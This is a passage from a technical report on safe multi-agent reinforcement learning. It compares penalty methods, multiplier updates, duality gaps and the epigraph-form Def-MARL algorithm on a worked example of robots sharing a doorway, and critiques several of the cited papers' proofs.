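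With a limit of two contacts, penalizing only the excess avoids the problem. The noisy crossing averages 0.5 contacts, so it incurs no penalty and is optimal for every β above 0.75. To apply this penalty, the training algorithm must estimate the expected number of contacts under the whole joint policy rather than add a fixed amount to the cost at each contact.

### An exact penalty in policy optimisation

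*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces P3O, an algorithm based on such a penalty. P3O extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. At each update, P3O estimates the expected violation of the new policy and adds a linear penalty if the estimate is above the limit. Otherwise, the update is the same as in ordinary PPO.

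The paper claims that the penalised and constrained updates have the same solutions once the weight is at least the largest true multiplier. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum minimises the weighted sum at the true multipliers, which can fail without convexity. In the cosine example, with a linear penalty on the excess weighted at the true multiplier of 0.75, the penalised objective is 0.8 at the constrained optimum but 0.3 at x = π/2, so the constrained optimum does not minimise it.

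The ideal objective sets no upper limit on the weight, but a second theorem in the paper gives a reason not to make it too large. P3O predicts the new policy's violations from data that the old policy collected, and in the worst case the resulting error in the objective grows in proportion to the weight. Zhang, Shen and colleagues deal with this error by rescaling their estimates to a standard range and using a weight of 20, and they report stable results over a wide range of weights.

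In tests with a single learner, P3O did well against methods current in 2022. On a task where a four-legged robot must run in a circle while staying within a narrow strip, P3O had an average reward of 254 and a cost of 46, under the limit of 50. A version of PPO with a multiplier stayed further below the limit than necessary, with a reward of 190 and a cost of 28. On a task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, P3O again had the highest reward, but its average cost of 0.51 was slightly above the limit of 0.5.

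The multi-agent test used three agents that each had to reach a destination while keeping collisions to at most 0.5 per episode. The agents did not share observations during execution. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained one version with separate critics and another with a central critic. Both improved the reward while keeping collisions under control, but the version with the central critic had a higher reward and satisfied the limit more strictly. The only comparison was with a multi-agent version of PPO that did not enforce the limit. The test therefore shows that an exact penalty can work for a small team, but does not show that it works better than an ordinary fixed penalty or a multiplier.

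In the more recent *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use P3O as a baseline and are more critical of it. They write that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, without which they give overly cautious policies or persistent violations. They add that the large weights in P3O can amplify errors in the estimated gradients, which is consistent with P3O's own error bound. In their test with a simulated one-legged robot, P3O had a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, just within the limit of 25. Their own method, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty on the excess, had a return of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1. A standard multiplier method had a return of only 607, so the result does not favour multipliers over exact penalties in general. The test also compares complete algorithms, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the penalty weight.

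### Penalties that depend on a running total

Another approach, from Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, is to add the number of violations so far in the episode to the agent's state. A robot allowed two contacts can then stop after the second, which it could not do without this count. If the total exceeds the limit, the penalty is a weight λ times all the violations in the episode, including those within the limit.

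A large enough finite penalty weight λ provably makes every optimal policy of the penalised problem satisfy the average constraint, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a policy is the best one that satisfies it. With an infinite weight, the problem becomes one in which no episode may exceed the limit.

Suppose that in the original narrow doorway, "orderly" has one contact in half of its episodes and three in the other half, so that it meets the average limit of two. Only the episodes with three contacts incur a penalty, and "orderly" scores 9 + 1.5λ. "Rush" scores 4 + 6λ and "stay" scores 10. "Rush" wins for λ below 1 and "stay" for λ above 1, so large weights give a feasible policy but never the constrained optimum. If the penalty applied only to the excess in each episode, "orderly" would score 9 + 0.5λ and "rush" 4 + 4λ, and "orderly" would win for λ between about 1.43 and 2.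 This range still has an upper end because the penalty applies to each episode that exceeds two contacts, even though the limit concerns only the average.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, with a 5% chance of a random move at each step. The limit on the expected cost was 2. After 1,000 episodes, both of their algorithms met the limit, while a competing method earned a higher reward but had more than twice the allowed cost. With one of the algorithms, fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, and a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect. In the main algorithms, the weight falls by 5% at regular intervals if every recent episode was below the limit, until it reaches a floor. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weight and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

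These experiments involved single learners. A team would have to share a counter during execution, which would change what each agent observes and therefore which joint policies are available.

### Shaping terms that cancel out

Some additions to the objective leave its optimum in place at any weight, because their total is the same for every policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes them. Designers often give a learner extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. In one example from the paper, a learner riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in small circles near the start.

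Potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the environment moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Moving towards a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back cancels it. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum does not depend on the policy, so all policies keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues prove that no other kind of shaping based on transitions between states can guarantee this without knowledge of the environment and its original reward.

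The same property means potential-based shaping cannot enforce a safety limit. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is −2 whenever two robots touch and 0 otherwise. The team loses 2 when a contact begins and regains 2 when it ends. In the wider doorway, the team still loses a total of 4 under "rush", 7 under "orderly" and 10 under "stay", so "rush" remains the best policy. Shaping is useful only when the objective already has the right optimum, for example because it includes an exact penalty, and the designer wants to help training find it.

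In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the theory to several agents and proved that this form of shaping does not change which joint policies are Nash equilibria. In their experiments, though, it changed which joint policy the agents ended up with. Shaping influences what agents try early in training. For agents that learn a table of action values, they proved that shaping is equivalent to starting with different values in the table.

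This matters when a team has both a good and a bad equilibrium. Suppose "orderly" and "stay" are both equilibria in the doorway. A potential that increases as the robots approach the door encourages early attempts to cross, which may lead them to "orderly". A potential that increases with the distance between them may keep them at "stay". "Orderly" has the lower cost under both potentials, and the shaping changes only the chance that the team learns it.

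## Adjusting the penalty during training

Instead of relying on a weight chosen in advance, a multiplier method measures the violation during training and corrects the weight. Its training objective, the Lagrangian, contains the limit d:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(V(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For any single value of λ, this ranks the joint policies as a fixed penalty does, so what matters is how λ changes.

### The two updates

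The method alternates between two steps:

1. In the policy update, the algorithm holds λ still and changes the joint policy to lower J(π) + λV(π). It may solve this problem completely or take only a few small steps.
2. In the multiplier update, it estimates V(π) and replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(V(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

If the team breaks the limit, V(π) − d is positive and λ rises, so the next policy update penalizes violations more heavily. If the team is below the limit, λ falls, and the next update puts more emphasis on the task. The process can settle only when the team is exactly at the limit, or when it is below the limit and λ is zero, in which case the limit has no influence on the policy.

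The method works well on the earlier convex example, minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. At weight λ the best choice is x = 3 − λ/2. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, λ takes the values 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and x takes the values 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Each round halves the distance to the solution, which is x = 1 with a multiplier of 4. If the constraint were x ≤ 5, x = 3 would already satisfy it and λ would stay at zero.

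### The best bound for the doorway

Suppose that for each policy we choose the λ that maximizes the Lagrangian. For a feasible policy, that λ can be zero, which leaves the task cost J. For an infeasible policy, the Lagrangian grows without bound as λ increases. Minimizing this maximum over policies is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

A multiplier method works in the opposite order. It finds the lowest Lagrangian at each λ and moves λ towards the value where this minimum is highest. Each minimum is a lower bound on the constrained optimum, and the duality gap is the distance between the constrained optimum and the best of these bounds. In the original narrow doorway, with a limit of two contacts, the numbers are:

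| λ | Rush: 4 + 4λ | Orderly: 9 | Stay: 10 − 2λ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The best lower bound is 8 minutes, at λ = 1, and the best of the three policies within the limit has an objective value of 9 minutes, so the duality gap is one minute.

Since no fixed weight selects "orderly", a method that fully solves the policy update never selects it. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.4 after "rush" and falls by 0.2 after "stay". Starting from 0.5, λ goes to 0.9, 1.3, 1.1 and back to 0.9. The team then repeats one round of "rush" and two of "stay" forever. A smaller step size narrows the swings of λ around 1, but the team still alternates between the two policies. Over a full cycle, the team averages 8 minutes and two contacts.

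### What a shared coin means for one episode

The controller from the start of the report makes all three robots rush with probability one third and otherwise keeps them still. It reproduces the averages above when the robots are at work. It reaches the bound exactly, so no other mix of the three policies can do better within the limit.

The plan averages two contacts per episode, which meets the limit, but one episode in three has six contacts and in the other two the robots never cross. Over five episodes, the chance of at least one six-contact episode is about 87%. The plan is optimal under an average constraint because the episodes without contacts offset those with six. If six contacts would wreck a robot, the designer should limit each episode separately, which would make this plan infeasible.

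The timing of the random draw also matters. The multiplier algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse returns the policy from a randomly drawn training iteration. If an engineer makes this draw once and installs the result, there is a one-in-three chance in the doorway example that the team will rush in every episode. The expected number of contacts is still two when averaged over the possible draws, but the installed robots will average either six or zero. Their long-run average will be two only if the engineer makes a new draw before each episode.

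### Why a single learner has no gap

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for a single learner with average constraints, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin.

The proof uses a policy's occupation measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected task cost and expected violation are both linear in these frequencies, so blending two policies' frequencies blends their costs and violations in the same proportions. For example, if one policy has a cost of 4 with six violations and another has a cost of 10 with none, an equal blend has a cost of 7 with three violations. A single learner can always produce the blended frequencies by choosing each action in a state with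 a probability equal to that action's share of the blended visits to the state.

The trade-off curve therefore cannot have a dent like the one in the doorway example. Randomising between the policies at any two points on the curve achieves every point on the straight line between them, so the curve between those points lies on or below the line. A learner restricted to deterministic policies may be able to reach only the two end points.

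A neural network cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that a good enough network can make the resulting loss as small as the designer likes. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the error in the occupation measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε, so long horizons require a closer match.

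Even when the duality gap is zero, training may fail to reach the optimal values. Computing even one lower bound requires finding the best policy for some λ, which is itself a non-convex learning problem. Paternain and colleagues claim convergence to the optimal solution in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they describe their algorithm's result only as feasible and locally optimal. Even at the best multipliers, an optimal policy may break the requirements, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example of the two monitoring sites.

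The theorem also assumes that the environment follows one set of probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a learner that must prepare for the worst case within a range of possible environments. In one of its examples, this learner has a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment.

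### Two agents that have to agree

Chen and colleagues show that the theorem does not carry over to teams whose agents randomise independently. In their example, two agents choose between options A and B at every step, and the situation never changes. The team earns 1 when both agents choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Each step counts half as much as the one before it, so agreeing at every step earns a total of 2. Two constraints require the discounted total from agreeing on A to be at least 1/8, and the discounted total from agreeing on B to be at least 1/8.

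Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose A. The problem is then

maximise 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8.

One optimum is p = q = 1/4. The agents agree on A with probability 1/16, which just satisfies the first constraint, and on B with probability 9/16. Their total reward is 2 × 10/16 = 5/4. The other optimum, p = q = 3/4, swaps the options and gives the same reward. With a shared coin, the agents would always agree, half the time on each option, and earn 2. The best multiplier bound is also 2, so the gap between the bound and the optimal reward without a coin is 3/4.

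In their proof, fixing λ removes the separate limit, so the team does not need a shared random signal and its bound is the same as a single controller's. The controller can reach this bound because single learners have no gap. The team's gap therefore equals what it loses by not having a shared random signal. It is positive if and only if every optimal policy of the controller requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

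Chen and colleagues prove that every policy the multiplier method generates in this example is infeasible. In their simulation, the method switches between both agents always choosing A and both always choosing B. Either choice earns the full reward but leaves one of the two constraints completely unmet.

They also derive a general bound for the method. As training continues, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks towards zero, but the bound on constraint violations includes a term equal to twice the duality gap, which does not shrink. The example is stronger evidence than this theorem that violations can last, because the theorem's proof introduces a fixed comparison multiplier but later lets it vary between iterations.

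Chen and colleagues propose an alternative without multipliers. At each iteration, the algorithm checks the constraints. If one falls short by more than a tolerance, every agent changes its policy to improve that constraint. Otherwise, every agent changes its policy to improve the reward. In the A-or-B example, with suitable starting points and small steps, this method provably comes close to p = q = 1/4 or stays near it, and in their simulations the policies were feasible after about 2,500 iterations.

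A variation of the example reverses the ranking of the two methods and shows that avoiding the duality gap does not make a method reliable. Only agreement on A earns a reward, agreement on either option counts towards safety, and the safety total must be at least 1.8. The multiplier method finds the optimum at once, because the policy with the highest reward, always choosing A, is also safe. The alternative fails from any starting point where p + q = 1, including two agents that begin by choosing at random with equal probabilities. It keeps p + q at 1, so the safety total is 4p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1.

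### An apparent contradiction

A year earlier, in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) had claimed instead that the duality gap is zero for teams whose agents have private observations. (A POMDP is the standard model of decisions under partial observation.) Their agents also randomise independently, so shared randomness cannot explain the disagreement.

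Part of the explanation is that the two papers allow different policies. Chen and colleagues consider agents that choose based only on the current state, so in the A-or-B example their probabilities are the same at every step. Khan and Subramanian let each agent use its whole history, which includes how many steps have passed, so both agents can choose A at the first step and B at every later one. The first step has weight 1 and all later steps together also have weight 1, so the team earns 2 and each safety total is 1. The agents don't need the coin to reach this result, and the gap disappears.

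A timetable doesn't help if the agents choose only once. Suppose the example ends after the first step and the constraints require each kind of agreement to have a probability of at least 1/16. Independent agents can then earn at most 5/8, while agents that share a coin flip would earn 1.

| What the agents can use | Best reward, repeated choice | Best reward, single choice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent randomness, same probabilities at every step | 5/4 | 5/8 |
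| Independent randomness and a timetable | 2 | 5/8 |
| A shared coin | 2 | 1 |
| Best multiplier bound | 2 | 1 |

The single choice satisfies the assumptions of the 2023 theorem but has a gap of 3/8, so the theorem cannot hold as stated. Its proof uses a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of strategies, and the set of independent strategies is not convex. For example, suppose both agents always choose A under one strategy and always choose B under another. Under an even blend of the two, both agents choose A half the time and both choose B the other half, which they cannot do if they choose independently.

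Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, now take the same view. They write that independent randomisation generally leads to a non-convex set of occupation measures, so strong duality may fail, and they cite the example by Chen and colleagues among others. They propose that the team draw a complete joint policy at random before it starts. One agent can make the draw and tell the others. Engineers could also copy the same list of random numbers into every robot before deployment, so the robots wouldn't need to communicate during the task.

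The 2025 paper also shows which kinds of randomness help. If the agents randomise independently, picking a whole policy at random before starting gains nothing over randomising at each step. If they share the random draw, they need only choose among deterministic joint policies. With finitely many possible observations, sharing the draw is also equivalent to having a coordinator who sees only the information common to all agents and gives each agent a rule for responding to its private observations. In each of these shared cases, the achievable occupation measures form a convex set.

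### What distributed methods guarantee

Many algorithms for teams use multipliers without addressing the gap. According to Chen and colleagues, two of the earlier distributed methods provably approach a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the Lagrangian. Approaching such a point does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit or has a good task cost. A third method splits each agent's policy into a base and a perturbation, and the proof covers only the perturbation while the base stays fixed.

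The multiplier-free algorithm of Chen and colleagues has a stronger guarantee but leaves a different error. This error is small when the benefit of a combined action is close to the sum of the benefits of each agent's own action, which is plausible for robots working in separate aisles. In the doorway, where coordination matters most, the guarantee is weakest because the effect of one robot's move depends heavily on what the others do.

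Other methods aim for a Nash equilibrium under constraints instead of the constrained optimum. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) studies potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. A team with one shared reward is a special case. The algorithm solves a constrained problem for each agent while the others keep their policies, then makes the change that improves the result most. It provably converges to a Nash policy when episodes have a fixed length and the states and actions fit in a table, and it also has guarantees for safe exploration.

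This algorithm needs central coordination. *Independent Learning In Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes that requirement with a method in which each agent observes only the shared state and its own actions and rewards. The method is designed to find an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. Either result is useful for agents that learn separately, but neither ensures the lowest task cost within the limit, because reaching it might require several agents to change their policies together.

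### Why multipliers oscillate

The doorway cycle occurs because no value of λ makes a policy with exactly two contacts optimal. Multipliers can also oscillate when a suitable policy exists, because the two updates respond to each other with a delay.

The step size alone can cause this. In the convex example with x ≤ 1, increasing η from 1 to 4 makes λ alternate between 0 and 8 and x between 3 and −1. At λ = 0, x exceeds the limit by 2, so the update adds 8 to λ, which is twice the correct multiplier. At λ = 8, x is 2 below the limit, so the update subtracts 8 and returns λ to 0.

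Small steps do not always prevent oscillation. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, x, equal to its expected number of contacts. Each contact saves four minutes and the limit on x is 1, so the Lagrangian is −4x + λ(x − 1). Training should settle at x = 1 and λ = 4.

At x = 1 and λ = 3, the penalty on contacts is too low, so x rises. That exceeds the limit, so λ rises too. When λ reaches 4, x has reached 2, so λ keeps rising even though it now has the right value. It peaks at 5, when x is back at 1 and falling. If both numbers change smoothly and at equal rates, they circle the solution indefinitely, with x moving between 0 and 2. The multiplier depends on the sum of past violations, so it still reflects them after the policy has changed.

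One way to damp this cycle is to make the weight depend on the current violation as well. An augmented Lagrangian does so by combining a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. For an inequality limit it has the form

J(π) + [max(0, λ + ρ(V(π) − d))² − λ²]/(2ρ),

where ρ is a positive constant. Differentiating it shows that each small policy update follows an ordinary weighted sum with the effective weight max(0, λ + ρ(V(π) − d)). This weight rises as soon as the violation does, without waiting for λ, and it falls as soon as the violation does. In the circling example with ρ = 2, λ rises from 3 to 4 without overshooting, and x goes up to about 1.37 before returning to 1.

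The quadratic term can also change the objective's curvature so that the constrained optimum becomes a minimum. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.6, the constrained optimum was a maximum of the weighted sum at the true multiplier, λ = 0.75. The weighted sum has a curvature of −1.25 there, and the quadratic term adds 0.64ρ, so the constrained optimum is a local minimum once ρ exceeds about 1.95. At this λ, it is the global minimum once ρ exceeds 6.25. Unlike an ordinary quadratic penalty, the augmented version can reach the limit exactly with a finite ρ, because λ provides the slope that offsets the gain from a small violation.

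In the doorway example, with λ = 1 and ρ = 1, "rush" scores 16, "stay" scores 9.5 and "orderly" scores 9. "Orderly" therefore minimises the augmented objective despite the duality gap, and λ stays at 1 because "orderly" has exactly two contacts. To find "orderly", the algorithm must minimise the augmented objective itself. If it only computes the effective weight and then fully solves the resulting weighted sum, it will again choose either "rush" or "stay".

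A standard learning algorithm can minimise J + λV by adding a penalty at every contact, but it can't handle the squared term this way, because the square of an expected total is not a sum of per-contact penalties. It has to estimate the whole team's expected violation and change the policy gradually. If the estimate is noisy, a large ρ makes the weight noisy too. Damping therefore makes η somewhat easier to choose, but ρ must also be chosen carefully.

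### Putting the multiplier into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the changes in λ instead of suppressing them. They include the multipliers in the state the agent observes and train a policy that can respond to any multiplier values. After training, the multipliers continue to change according to the violations the agent has just measured. They prove that this procedure can solve constrained problems that no fixed weights can solve.

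In the monitoring example, when an agent has neglected one of the two sites, the multiplier for that site rises until a visit becomes worthwhile. Once the agent has visited often enough, the multiplier falls and the agent moves on. In this way it divides its time in the required proportions.

Updating the multiplier during training can also coordinate a team. Suppose the three robots at the narrow door update one shared λ after every episode, as in the cycle above. They all rush when λ is 0.9 and all stay when it is 1.3 or 1.1, so they rush in every third episode and average 8 minutes and two contacts without tossing a coin. The shared λ, which depends on their past contacts, determines when they rush.

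This works only if each robot knows the contacts of the whole team. If each robot counts only its own contacts, a collision between two of them raises their multipliers but not the third robot's, and the robots may then disagree about whether to rush. Each rush still has six contacts, so the procedure controls the average over many episodes but does not make any single rush safer.

### Why a limit of zero is different

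For a hard constraint, written as an average constraint with d = 0, the multiplier update becomes

λ ← λ + ηV(π), with V(π) ≥ 0.

The added term cannot be negative, so λ never decreases. λ always equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations measured so far. Collisions from the first hours of training, when the robots could barely steer, therefore contribute as much as recent ones.

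This is harmless in some problems. In the earlier example of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, we can measure the violation as the excess, max(0, x − 1). With η = 1, λ then rises through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, while x approaches 1. If we square the excess instead, no finite λ brings x down to 1, so λ keeps growing, although more and more slowly. Getting x down to 1.01 requires λ = 99, which takes about 333,000 updates.

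The two cases differ in whether a finite best multiplier exists. Slater's condition normally guarantees one for problems without a gap, so Khan and Subramanian assume it when they claim a finite multiplier for teams. With a limit of zero, the condition cannot hold, because no policy has fewer than zero violations. Some problems still have a finite multiplier, as the linear excess shows, but the condition no longer guarantees one. Capping λ does not restore the guarantee. Chen and colleagues set their cap inversely proportional to the safety margin in Slater's condition, so it becomes infinite as the margin shrinks to zero.

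Noise during training makes the one-way update more dangerous. In the wider doorway, the orderly crossing involves no contact, so it is the constrained optimum for a limit of zero. Suppose random exploration adds an average of 0.5 contacts to each crossing during training but stops once the robots are deployed. Let η be 0.01, and let the algorithm find the best policy after every update.

The robots first rush, making six contacts each time, and λ reaches 0.6 after ten updates. They then cross in order, as they should, but exploration still adds 0.005 to λ at every update. After about 1,080 more updates, λ passes 6 and "stay" has the lowest score. The robots then remain in front of the door and make no contact, so λ stops changing. The update cannot lower λ, even if the engineer turns off exploration.

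A small positive allowance d lets λ fall as well as rise. With d = 0.6, the same crossing would lower λ by 0.001 each time, but the designer would also be accepting up to 0.6 expected contacts from the deployed team. The designer could instead measure violations without exploration, so that λ stops rising once the robots have learned to cross without contact. This requires additional test episodes and only works if the robots can avoid contact completely.

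## Searching for the lowest cost a safe team can meet

With a limit of zero, a multiplier can rise but never fall. The epigraph form replaces the multiplier with an upper bound z on the task cost. The problem is then to find the lowest z that some safe joint policy can meet.

### From the constrained problem to a ceiling

Let h(π) be the worst violation under a joint policy, meaning the highest value that a safety measure reaches for any agent at any time. It is positive if the team ever breaks the rule. Otherwise it is zero or negative, and its size shows the safety margin. The problem with a hard constraint is then to minimise J(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0. Zhang and colleagues restate it in three steps:

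1. Introduce the ceiling, and minimise z over all pairs of z and π with h(π) ≤ 0 and J(π) ≤ z. The lowest possible z is the task cost of the best safe policy.
2. Merge the two conditions. Two numbers are both at most zero exactly when the larger one is, so the condition becomes max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0.
3. Separate the two searches. Some policy meets the condition for a given z exactly when the policy with the smallest maximum does.

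The result is

minimise z subject to min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0.

The inner problem is to find the best policy under a given ceiling, and the outer problem is to find the lowest ceiling whose inner value is at most zero. The term "epigraph" comes from geometry, where it means the set of points on or above a function's graph.

Suppose the robots at the wider doorway must avoid all contact. "Rush" has a task cost of 4 and a worst violation of 0.5, an orderly crossing ("cross") has 7 and −0.5, and "stay" has 10 and −1.

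| Ceiling z | Rush: max{0.5, 4 − z} | Cross: max{−0.5, 7 − z} | Stay: max{−1, 10 − z} | Inner minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The inner minimum first reaches zero at z = 7, so the search returns "cross". The last row shows why the ceiling has to be as low as possible. At z = 12 all three policies are well under the ceiling, so only their safety margins matter, and "stay" has the widest.

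The derivation does not need convexity, so the search still works when the trade-off curve has a dent. In the original narrow doorway, with its limit of two expected contacts, we can use V(π) − 2 in place of the worst violation. At a ceiling of z = 9, "rush" scores 4, "orderly" scores 0 and "stay" scores 1. At any lower ceiling, all three scores are positive. The search therefore returns "orderly", which no fixed weight selects.

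### Why no exchange rate enters

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between violations and task cost, but the maximum doesn't, because it is at most zero exactly when both of its terms are. If the designer multiplies h by 60, the condition max{60h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0 holds for the same policies as before, and the answer is still "cross" at seven minutes.

The scale of h can still affect training at other ceilings. If h is ten times as large, "rush" scores 5 at z = 5 and "cross" scores 2, so "cross" now solves the inner problem there. The inner value is positive either way, so no safe policy meets a ceiling of five minutes.

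A small policy update reduces the violation if the violation is larger than the task cost's excess over the ceiling z, and reduces the task cost if the excess is larger. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large z does not enlarge the updates as a large multiplier does, because z is only subtracted from the cost.

This can also remove a local optimum. In the cosine example, with a limit of 0.6 on sin x, the inner objective is max{sin x − 0.6, cos x − z}. The violation term rises with x and the cost term falls, so their maximum has a single lowest point for every z. At z = 0.8 this point is the constrained optimum, and a descent algorithm reaches it from either side. The weighted sum at the true multiplier was highest, and therefore worst, at the same point.

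Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use the same property for a different trade-off. Designers often give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, weighted against the team's task reward, and a large bonus can distract the team from its task. Son and colleagues instead maximise exploration while requiring the team to perform its task at least as well as a reference policy. They replace the ceiling with an exploration budget for each agent, so they don't use a weight to combine the two rewards.

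### How Def-MARL trains a team

Zhang and colleagues turn the epigraph form into an algorithm called Def-MARL (distributed epigraph form multi-agent reinforcement learning). It is designed for identical agents that observe and communicate within a limited radius, although they can relay messages further. Each agent has a safety measure that depends on its own observation. The environment is deterministic.

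Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the situation at every step, and Def-MARL gets one by treating the ceiling as a budget. If the next step has a task cost of l, the rest of the episode has to meet the ceiling

z′ = z − l.

For example, robots that have used one of their seven minutes have six left. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value of the current situation is the larger of the present safety measure and the value of the next situation under the ceiling z′. The best action therefore depends only on the current state and the remaining budget.

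Training repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a random starting state and a random ceiling between z_min and z_max.
2. The agents act, and the algorithm lowers the ceiling by the task cost of each step.
3. A central critic learns to predict the team's remaining task cost, and a local critic learns to predict each agent's worst future violation from that agent's observation.
4. PPO adjusts the policy to lower the larger of the predicted violation and the predicted cost minus z.

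The policy receives z as an input along with the observation, so one network learns to act under every ceiling in the range. On a single desktop graphics card, 100,000 training steps took about six hours, compared with five for a fixed penalty. Because training is centralized, memory limits team size, and Zhang and colleagues could not train more than 16 agents.

### How the agents choose a ceiling

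The central critic is not available once the team is at work, so the agents cannot check whether J(π) ≤ z. Instead, each agent looks for the lowest ceiling z_i at which its local critic predicts that the agent will stay safe. A standard root-finding method can search for this single number quickly. Agents that are in contact then exchange their values and all adopt the highest. They repeat the search at every step, so they don't need to keep track of the team's costs.

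The doorway example shows why checking safety is enough. The inner problem selects "rush" for ceilings below 6.5, "cross" from 6.5 to 10.5 and "stay" above that. The lowest ceiling with a safe policy is 6.5, which is half a minute less than crossing actually takes, but the selected policy is still "cross". Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, if training has solved the inner problem exactly for every ceiling, the policy for the lowest safe ceiling is a constrained optimum.

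Their main theorem states that the agents' separate searches give the same result as a central one:

z = max over i of z_i, where z_i is the lowest ceiling at which agent i is safe.

The theorem assumes that no two ceilings lead to the same task cost. The proof uses this assumption to show that raising the ceiling above the central solution never increases the team's worst violation. The doorway does not meet the assumption, because every ceiling between 6.5 and 10.5 leads to a cost of seven minutes, but the conclusion still holds there.

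The proof then applies this result about the whole team to each agent separately, which is not justified. Suppose that two robots have to avoid separate obstacles and can choose among three joint policies:

| Joint policy | Task cost | Worst violation of robot 1 | Worst violation of robot 2 | Ceilings at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | below 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 4.5 to 6.7 |
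| C | 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | above 6.7 |

Robot 1 is safe at the lowest ceiling it tries, and robot 2 is safe from 4.5 upwards. The higher of their two values is 4.5, so the team follows B and robot 1 hits its obstacle. A central search would continue to 6.7 and return C. With only three policies, many ceilings lead to the same cost, but one can add a continuous range of policies so that the example meets the assumption and still fails in the same way.

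The theorem would hold if each agent's own safety never got worse as the ceiling rose. For two robots that can only collide with each other, this condition follows from the team result, because both robots always have the same violation.

### What the proofs do not cover

The epigraph form has the same optimum as the constrained problem, but training may not find it. For the inner problem, Zhang and colleagues establish convergence only to a locally optimal policy. If training gets stuck at "stay" for every ceiling z, the inner value remains positive until z reaches 10, and a central search returns ten minutes instead of seven. Zhang and colleagues also write that Def-MARL can reach the global optimum, but their evidence is a set of runs in a simulated corridor.

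One attempt at a stronger guarantee failed. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) studied a single learner that must meet its limits in the worst of several possible environments. It showed that in a weighted sum, the pull towards lower cost and the pull towards fewer violations can cancel out at a poor policy, so that training stops there. The epigraph form follows only one pull at a time, which the paper claimed rules out poor stopping points.

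Kitamura and colleagues have since withdrawn this claim in an erratum. The proof relied on an identity that is false in general, and their later work shows that worst-case problems of this kind can have several local minima. Even in a standard special case, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The erratum concerns worst-case problems and does not contradict anything proved about Def-MARL, but it shows that replacing a sum with a maximum does not guarantee a successful search.

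Zhang and colleagues describe further limits of their method. The safety guarantee requires optimal policies and value functions, which neural networks only approximate. The theory leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays. It also requires connected agents to agree on z, but in the main experiments each agent used its own z_i. They acknowledge that the guarantee of optimality may not hold in that case.

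### Testing the buffer, the range and the communication

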